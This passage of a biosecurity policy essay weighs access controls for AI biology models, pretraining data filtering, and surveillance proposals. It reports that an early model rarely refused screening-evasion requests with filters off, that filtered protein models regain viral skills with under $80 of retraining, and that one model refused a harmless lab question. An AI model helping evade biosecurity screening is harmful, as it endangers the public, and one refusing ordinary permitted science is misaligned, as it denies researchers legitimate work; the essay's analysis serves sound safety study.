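A second proposal, *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026), holds that nobody can reliably tell whether a designed protein is dangerous, so companies should pay more attention to the user. Its model is banking, where "know your customer" rules require a bank to verify its customers' identities before it monitors their transactions.

The scheme has three layers. A researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms their identity and vouches for the project. Software then compares the model's outputs with known pathogens and hazardous functions. Finally, the company that hosts the model looks for patterns over time that do not fit the user's stated purpose.

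For example, someone developing a flu vaccine would produce designs that resemble flu proteins. The software would flag them, and a reviewer would see that they fit the project. The same designs would get a closer review if they came from someone who had claimed to be studying mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. A person, rather than software, would decide whether to suspend anyone.

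This use of context is the best part of the proposal because it gives reviewers a way to deal with false alarms, which they would need. Anthropic is offering 10,000 discounted or free seats to scientists, and a monitor that wrongly flagged 5 percent of that many users would flag about 500 innocent people. A reviewer who knows what each of them is working on could clear many quickly.

Feldman and colleagues would also exclude people on existing government lists, such as those under sanctions, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. This is narrower than the ban on restricted persons. Harris was convicted of wire fraud, so the rule on convictions would not exclude him.

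The proposal assumes that institutions will vouch carefully because they would lose access if their users misused the tools. FSAP's history suggests that this incentive is not always enough. Texas A&M failed to report an infection even though it risked losing its federal registration. A university also wants its scientists to have the latest tools, and the office that approves requests may know little about any particular user.

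NIH's draft biosafety policy might help a little, because NIH wants to strengthen the institutional committees that review biological research, and Feldman and colleagues treat having such a committee as one sign that an institution is trustworthy. But the draft covers laboratory research, so it would not by itself give the committees experience with entirely computational work.

Companies that revoke someone's access would share the name with other companies, so that the person could not switch to another model. But one company's mistake could then shut an innocent scientist out of most AI tools for biology. Successful appeals against select agent refusals suggest that such mistakes are likely, so a shared list would also need an appeal process.

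### What a 2023 study expected

The fullest attempt to draw lessons for AI from the select agent system is a 2023 study by Anderson-Samways and Acharya, written before any of these programs existed. They acknowledged that some of their lessons came from general ideas about regulation or from proposals AI experts already favored, rather than from evidence about FSAP. Three of the lessons are specific enough to compare with what has happened since.

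The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) regulates a laboratory as soon as it holds a select agent, long before anyone makes a product from the work. The study suggested that developing high-risk AI could likewise require a license, while lower-risk projects would not. The US government has not introduced such a license. The trusted access programs apply later, when a customer wants to use a finished model.

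An unfinished model cannot infect the people who study it, as anthrax can, but someone could steal it, and the developer's staff can use it before any customer does. Anthropic's work on the 30 biology models shows how much a company may do with a model it has not released. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that the company's biology work has also expanded beyond computers to a laboratory. FSAP would cover that laboratory only if it held a select agent, and customer checks do not apply to a company's own scientists. The case for some oversight before release is therefore stronger than it was in 2023, especially for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

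**Expert inspectors.** The study found that federal inspectors mostly had the expertise to regulate laboratories, but it warned that governments had struggled to hire AI specialists. It is still unclear whether they could staff an inspectorate. OpenAI names the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute among its biosecurity partners, and it uses outside groups to test models before release. Governments have therefore found some specialists, but those specialists lack an inspector's authority. They see only what the company agrees to show them, whereas a Federal Select Agent Program inspector can arrive unannounced and close a room.

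NIST's new job of testing DNA screening systems comes closest to what the study recommends. This is a narrower task than judging a general AI model, and the results will be an early sign of whether the government can do technical testing at all quickly.

The lesson followed best is to combine lists with risk assessment. The proposal for four access levels sorts tools by category and then adjusts for risk, and the bank-style scheme combines fixed exclusions with the institution's judgment. OpenAI has fixed tiers but also reviews each organization's intended use. All three are voluntary, however, and they face the problem the study identified in biology, because experts do not yet agree on how to measure a model's danger. Companies have improvised assessments for their own products.

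The study's fallback for that situation was to slow or pause AI development, or invest more in safety, until the measurements improved. Developers have not slowed down. OpenAI launched its first Rosalind model in April 2026 and had a version based on GPT-6 before the end of the year.

### Small, foreign and unaffiliated researchers

Checks based on institutional affiliation are easiest to pass for people at well-known institutions. A reviewer in California will recognize a Harvard email address but may know nothing about a new laboratory in Nairobi. For this reason, several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person, not an automated system, to judge each case.

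When GPT-Rosalind launched in April, only US enterprise customers could apply, but in September OpenAI opened it to eligible organizations worldwide. The Academic Plan is still only for US universities, so a university laboratory in Kenya would need a commercial agreement or a place in the biodefense program. That program accepts applicants from any country, including nonprofits and smaller companies, if their work is defensive. A foreign laboratory studying ordinary crop genetics might therefore find it harder to get the model than one studying pandemics, even though the crop research is less sensitive.

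Independent researchers have less access. Anthropic's free seats require a principal investigator or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution. Any researcher can apply for its separate research credits, worth up to $50,000 per project, but biologists who receive them are still limited to Opus-class models.

Feldman and colleagues see little reason why someone outside an institution should have independent access to tools that could design a pandemic agent. For exceptions, they propose sponsorship, in which an institution vets an outside researcher and takes responsibility for that person. They suggest that a refusal to sponsor someone would be a warning sign, but it would be a poor one because universities would probably refuse many harmless people. A university has little to gain from sponsoring a stranger and could lose its own access if it chose badly.

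APIs could reduce the burden of access controls. A small laboratory may lack the computers and technical staff to run an open model, so a hosted version with simple registration can be more useful to it than an unrestricted download. But hosting is expensive, and academic developers with high staff turnover may be unable to keep checking users year after year. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access responsibly. This would avoid one mistake of the select agent rules, which left many public health and veterinary laboratories to pay for their own security.

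A researcher who fails an AI access check can generally keep working with a weaker model in the meantime, whereas one waiting for FBI clearance can do little or no work with the germ. The difference between weaker and stronger models will matter more if the strongest become a normal part of biological research.

### A contract and a criminal law

A company can act much faster than a government. OpenAI's terms for mainline models let it suspend or end a customer's access whenever it thinks safety requires it, without giving a refund or proving anything to a court. It can change the terms by posting an update. The government, by contrast, needs a conviction to imprison someone and usually takes years to revise the select agent list.

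The same freedom gives customers little protection. The company makes the rules, investigates violations and decides penalties, and it earns money from the customers it approves. GAO objected when federal agencies could oversee their own laboratories, and a company that vets its own customers has a similar conflict of interest. It might be too lenient with a large drug company and too quick to drop a small laboratory that brings in little revenue.

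Breaking OpenAI's terms can still be costly. The customer must cover third-party claims resulting from a prohibited use of its access, and the clause sets no upper limit. For a private university, the bill could far exceed a fine under the select agent rules. A state university might not have to pay, because the clause exempts government bodies that cannot legally make such a promise.

But a contract with the company doesn't bind someone who steals a password or gets a copy of a model from a careless customer. Knowingly possessing anthrax bacteria without registration is a crime, however the person got them. No federal law makes it a crime simply to possess a powerful biological AI model, and such a law would be hard to write while experts disagree about which models are dangerous.

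Lying to get access is a simpler problem. If someone lied to obtain GPT-Rosalind today, prosecutors would have to look for a general law that applied, as they did after Harris ordered plague bacteria. Congress could make such a lie a specific offense without first determining how dangerous each model is, because the company would already have decided that the model required a check.

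## Whether targeted controls hold as AI capability spreads

Under the select agent rules, the FBI checks about 9,000 people and leaves everyone else alone. Controlling a few holders like this works best under four conditions:

- The dangerous thing is scarce.
- The authorities can find out who holds it.
- It is hard to copy.
- An attacker cannot do without it.

The material for nuclear weapons comes close to meeting all four. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have ever had one.

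Biology and AI meet the conditions less well. In the table, an open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

| Condition | Stored pathogens | AI models on a company's servers | Open-weight models | Physical steps after a design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | A few are, such as smallpox, but most exist in nature | Yes, for the strongest models | No | Skill is fairly scarce, but much of the equipment is common |
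| Holders identifiable | Yes, if they register | Yes | No | Many DNA buyers are, but most equipment owners are not |
| Hard to copy | No, because germs multiply | Yes, unless someone steals the model | No | Yes, for machines and hands-on skill |
| Attacker cannot do without it | Sometimes | Only if freely available models are not good enough | Unclear | Yes, for now |

Stored pathogens have never met all four conditions, but the rules probably still lowered the risk from outsiders. The Ames strain of anthrax was scarce enough for investigators to trace it to 18 laboratories, even though any of them could have grown more. A control can therefore be useful when a condition holds only partly, but it weakens with each condition that fails.

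### Models that stay on a company's servers

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can correct a mistake for every user at once. In October 2026, OpenAI gave the biosecurity group SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version rarely refused requests related to evading screening when testers switched off the separate software that filters biology requests. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them and released the model on November 17. The versions with every safeguard switched on had refused throughout, so the weakness was in a backup safeguard.

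Trusted access programs depend on this central control. They also depend on the fourth condition, because checking the users of a restricted model achieves little if a freely available model can do the same job.

A small test suggests that open-weight models will already help with some ordinary biology work that Claude Opus 5.5 refuses. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a question from the molecular biologist Joshua Quick about a method for preparing patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds, but four leading open-weight models and the older Claude Opus 5 answered. Quick gave the two best open-weight answers, one of which cost five cents, 85 percent each and Opus 5's answer 75 percent.

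This test used one harmless question and one grader, so it does not establish that open-weight models are as good at dangerous work. But it shows how an overly strict safeguard can send legitimate scientists to models that no company monitors.

### Open-weight models

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, as the University of Oxford (2025) noted when it announced research on a possible safeguard. Developers would leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

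*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested removing text on sensitive biology from the training data of language models. The models kept their general abilities, and up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing material did not succeed. This looked promising for developers who wanted to release their models openly.

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a less encouraging result for biological AI tools. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of five sizes on protein sequences, using all the data for some versions and leaving out viral sequences for others. They then compared how well the versions performed on viral and other proteins, for example when predicting the effect of a mutation.

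Filtering out viral data made the models worse on viral proteins but left their performance on most other tasks about the same. The gap also grew with model size. Larger models are usually better at predicting mutations, but the filtered models got only 36 percent of that improvement on viral proteins, compared with 99 percent on other proteins.

The filtering was also cheap to undo. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models further on the withheld data, performance on viral proteins recovered almost completely. For the largest model, the computing cost less than $80. They estimated that undoing the filtering in the 2025 language models would cost less than $100. Ten thousand steps of further training is therefore inexpensive for anybody who has the data and knows how to train a model.

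The study covered one family of models and trained each version only once. It measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. A single family of viruses accounted for more than three-quarters of one of the main losses, so the average is a poor guide to any particular virus. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls the safeguard "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable."

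Filtering is still worth doing because it stops people who download a model and use it unmodified, but many developers don't do it. In a 2025 report, *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the Washington think tank CSIS counted only a handful of biological design tools with any such safeguard.

One finding from October favors controls on data. The filtered models did not infer the missing viruses from the ones they had seen, so anyone who wanted to restore the lost ability needed the right data. Most of that data is already public, so this control could protect new experimental results but not what has already been released. Keeping a tool's code private is not enough either, because *ReproBAIT* (2026), a companion study, found that AI agents could rebuild some biological tools from public descriptions, with mixed results.

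### From a design to a germ

A model's output is a file. To turn it into an organism, someone still needs things they can't download, including a workplace, equipment, materials and practice.

The number of people needed to develop a biological weapon may be falling. CSIS compares the US program of the Second World War, which employed about 4,500 people, with the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had fewer than two dozen technical members in the 1990s. In 2017 two Canadian scientists recreated an extinct relative of smallpox for about $100,000.

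These cases are hard to compare. The wartime program was national, Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed, and the Canadians were specialists doing legitimate research. Together they make it plausible that the work has become easier for experts. Aum Shinrikyo is better evidence that the work is difficult, because the cult had money, time and trained members and still failed.

AI could replace some of the missing expertise. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, AI agents matched or beat biologists with doctorates on well-documented technical procedures but had mixed results on tasks that called for creativity. These tasks are only part of the work. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far such tests are from an estimate of real-world risk. A high score does not show whether a beginner with an AI system could carry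 out the work by hand.

*The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, concludes that physical obstacles "still matter, but they are weakening." This seems right, but nobody knows how fast they are weakening.

### Bostrom's argument for monitoring everyone

Bostrom argues that if the physical obstacles disappeared and anyone with basic training could kill millions of people using ordinary supplies, targeted controls would fail and only very intensive monitoring could prevent disaster. His more general "vulnerable world hypothesis" holds that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless society changes drastically. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade.

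The argument relies on three features of the present world:

- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law in secret.
- Countries have no dependable way to solve problems that require all of them to cooperate.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls this group the "apocalyptic residual."

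He illustrates the danger by imagining a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Security checks on physicists would not help for long, because the secret would leak or someone else would discover it. Governments could not remove every piece of glass and metal. The threat of prison would not deter people who were willing to die.

Even a large reduction in the number of potential attackers might help little. If one attacker is enough, halving a group of 1,000 still leaves 500 people, any of whom could carry out the attack. Bostrom thinks halving the group might lower the risk from technologies of this kind by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take.

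That leaves catching people while they prepare. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon," in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that covering the whole world, at about $140 per person per year, would cost less than 1 percent of its economic output.

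Such a system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery could spread within days. Bostrom therefore suggests that governments could develop the capacity in advance but not use it fully until they need it.

Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, and he does not judge whether the benefits of such monitoring outweigh its dangers overall. He also supports some targeted controls. When a dangerous technique is new and difficult, only specialists in certain laboratories may be able to use it, and screening them could allow a few years to prepare other defenses. The select agent system already does roughly this kind of screening. Bostrom would also license amateur biologists and have a few closely watched companies make DNA for everyone else.

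### Objections to the argument

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson says that nobody has produced data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with guns, bombs or germs. He also warns that policies designed around extreme and unlikely cases tend to be bad. The lack of evidence for a trend is a good reason to doubt that the world is already vulnerable, but it is less reassuring about the future, since a single discovery could change the risk without a gradual rise first.

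Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At one in a million, there would be about 260 such people among 260 million US adults. The imaginary test described earlier would still wrongly flag about 13 million innocent people. Bostrom supposes that after the loss of several cities the public might accept locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. To stay within that ratio, a monitoring system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000.

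Bostrom acknowledges that the value of surveillance depends on whether officials can tell forbidden acts from permitted ones. Software that watches what people do might make this distinction, because assembling a bomb is a far more specific sign of a threat than looking anxious or having debts. Biology is harder to monitor because someone growing a virus for a vaccine may do much the same things as someone growing it for an attack, and a camera can't record their purpose.

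A government with enough surveillance to stop every plot can also use it to stop protests. Bostrom himself lists this danger, along with the risk that people with unusual lives or opinions could not keep them private from an intolerant majority. People may also say less if they know everything is recorded. The most serious objection is that a bad government with such a system might be impossible to remove, so the damage could be permanent. Leaving the system off until an emergency doesn't fully answer this, since officials would decide what counts as an emergency.

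In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that heavy surveillance and policing could radicalize people and so create more of the attackers they are meant to catch. His main illustration is a character in a Chinese science fiction novel whose treatment during the Cultural Revolution turns her against humanity. A novel is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible, and under Bostrom's assumptions even a few extra attackers could matter. Ćirković proposes first mapping which technologies are likely to become dangerous, so that governments could steer research away from them. Such a map would be valuable, but it would have to anticipate future discoveries.

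**Gaps between countries.** If one person with a germ could cause a pandemic, monitoring would have to work in every country. Bostrom accepts this and concludes that other states would need some way to compel a country that refused, even if its reason was to protect its citizens' privacy. Compelling that country would be harder than supplying the $140 tag.

Nobody has tried anything like the Panopticon, so nobody knows whether it would work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats this as an open research question and suggests that AI monitors could protect privacy if their memories were wiped after each check. This would reduce what officials could learn about innocent people, but the public would have to trust that the memories had been wiped.

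### The telephone records program

The United States has tried a much milder form of pervasive oversight. After September 11, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of nearly every US phone call. The records showed which numbers were in contact and when, but not what anyone said. The agency later relied on the USA PATRIOT Act for legal authority. According to POGO's *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, a single order to a phone company could cover more than 100 million people.

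The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a five-member federal watchdog, reviewed the program with access to classified information. Perez (2014) reported its findings for CNN. The board could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the program had helped identify one terrorist, whom the police would have found anyway. The board also concluded that the program was illegal. According to freegovinfo.info, it recommended ending bulk collection, with two members dissenting.

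Congress replaced the NSA's phone records program in 2015 with a narrower one, in which phone companies kept the records and the agency could request those connected to particular targets. The NSA still collected data on more than 19 million phone numbers in about seven months of 2018, a year with only 11 new targets. Some of that data may have come from earlier orders. A search that starts with a few suspects can spread quickly if it includes their contacts and their contacts' contacts.

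According to a 2020 PCLOB report, the narrower program cost more than $100 million over three years and produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI new information. The NSA also found errors in the data and breaches of the rules, which recurred after it tried to fix them. It suspended the program in early 2019 because of these problems, the cost and the program's limited value.

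The web-log search in the anthrax investigation was a smaller effort of the same kind, and it produced no suspects.

The phone program is good evidence against assuming that more data means more safety. It also shows that a capable agency can run such a system badly without meaning to. But Bostrom's proposed cameras would show what a person was making, whereas call records show only that two phones were in contact. The program was also secret until 2013, so it could hardly deter people who did not know it existed.

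The select agent rules have no clear record of stopping an attacker either, so it may seem unfair to fault phone records for lacking one. But the rules can work without catching anybody, by restricting access to dangerous germs, while phone records help only if an analyst finds something in them and acts in time.

### Proposals between the two extremes

Several proposals would cover far more people than the select agent system does but would stop well short of watching everyone.

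The Belfer Center report on AI-enabled biotechnology recommends federal licenses for sensitive laboratory equipment. The government would check buyers, approve purchases beforehand, register owners and track later sales. This would in effect extend the rules for moving anthrax to some laboratory machines. Licensing would have blocked the GAO investigators who used invented identities to obtain surplus federal equipment.

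Licensing suits machines better than software because machines can't be copied over the internet and must be delivered to an address. But many machines have ordinary uses, so requiring a license for freeze dryers, for example, would affect many harmless laboratories. The country also already has many unregistered machines. Licensing makes most sense for a short list of specialized equipment, starting with new sales. DNA synthesizers are an obvious candidate because someone who owns one may not need to order DNA from a supplier that screens orders.

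*Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 Belfer Center report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, starts from the view that dangerous abilities are spreading to more people. Its approach combines prevention with early detection, tracing an attack to its source, fast response and recovery. Fewer people have a reason to attempt an attack if it is likely to achieve little and investigators are likely to identify the attacker.

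Faster detection in 2001 would have let doctors give antibiotics sooner. The Belfer Center also wants to test wastewater and air for signs of disease. Such testing is pervasive oversight in one sense, because it covers everyone in a city, suspected or not. But it detects germs without needing to identify anyone, so it threatens privacy much less than phone records or cameras do.

Resilience cannot save the first victims, and it would not deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* doubts that defenses will be good enough against every kind of weapon. That is a reasonable objection to relying on defenses alone, but they are still worth improving because faster detection and vaccines also help against natural outbreaks, which are certain to happen.

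**Reaching laboratories at the margins.** *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, an August 2026 report from the AI policy research organization GovAI, focuses on accidents. It predicts that AI will bring more hobbyists, new companies and poorly funded laboratories into advanced biology. It calls them "gray zone" actors because their intentions are harmless or unclear but they work outside the usual rules or barely within them. The company in Reedley fits this description well.

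GovAI has four priorities:

- Anyone who wants an AI model with high-risk biological abilities should first have to show that their laboratory is safe.
- A central registry should collect reports of accidents and near misses that involve AI, building on existing systems such as the Federal Select Agent Program.
- Insurers, investors and funders should take safety standards into account.
- Automated laboratories should have containment standards and rules for when an experiment must stop for review.

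A safety certificate would improve on the current trusted access programs, in which companies rely heavily on what customers say about themselves. An outside inspector might also notice work that a laboratory had not disclosed. Involving insurers and investors could extend oversight to private companies that never apply for a federal grant.

But a laboratory that uses only open-weight models would not need the certificate, and someone planning an attack would probably avoid asking for one. GovAI accepts that safety measures cannot replace controls aimed at deliberate attacks. Safety measures would improve security mainly by reducing the number of careless laboratories, so that a secretive one stands out more.

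### How many people would have to be covered

People who favor targeted controls and those who think only mass monitoring would be enough can agree on most of the facts so far. Both can accept that open-weight models can't be recalled and that such monitoring would be dangerous. They disagree mainly about how much skill and material an attacker will still need in a few years, which largely determines how many people a control would have to cover.

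We can connect the two with a simple calculation by assuming that one person in a million would commit mass murder if they could, and that people with the ability are as likely as others to want to.

| People able to cause mass deaths | Expected number who would do it |
|---|---|
| 8,902 (as many as had active FBI assessments in 2024) | 0.009 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 1 |
| 260 million (all US adults) | 260 |
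| 8 billion (roughly everyone in the world) | 8,000 |

In the top row, the chance that the group contains one such person is less than 1 percent before any vetting. In the row for US adults, a system that stopped nine out of ten attackers would still miss 26. Keeping the necessary skills and materials scarce therefore reduces risk more than vetting people well, and it is the only approach that works without watching the general population.

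The one-in-a-million rate is a guess and may be wrong for insiders. If the Justice Department was right about Bruce Ivins, the attacker was one of roughly 420 people who might have had access to the flask. That is only one case, and the letters killed five people rather than thousands, but it is a reason to keep vetting even a very small group.

If hands-on skill remains a serious obstacle, the real number would probably stay near the top of the table. The right people to cover would then be laboratories, DNA buyers and owners of specialized machines, most of whom can be found. If AI and automated laboratories replace that skill, the number would probably move down the table. With each row down, targeted controls become less adequate and monitoring produces more false alarms.

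Trials in which beginners attempt harmless laboratory work, with and without AI, address this question more directly than tests on a computer. Researchers would have to repeat the trials often, because a result for one year's models may not hold for the next year's.
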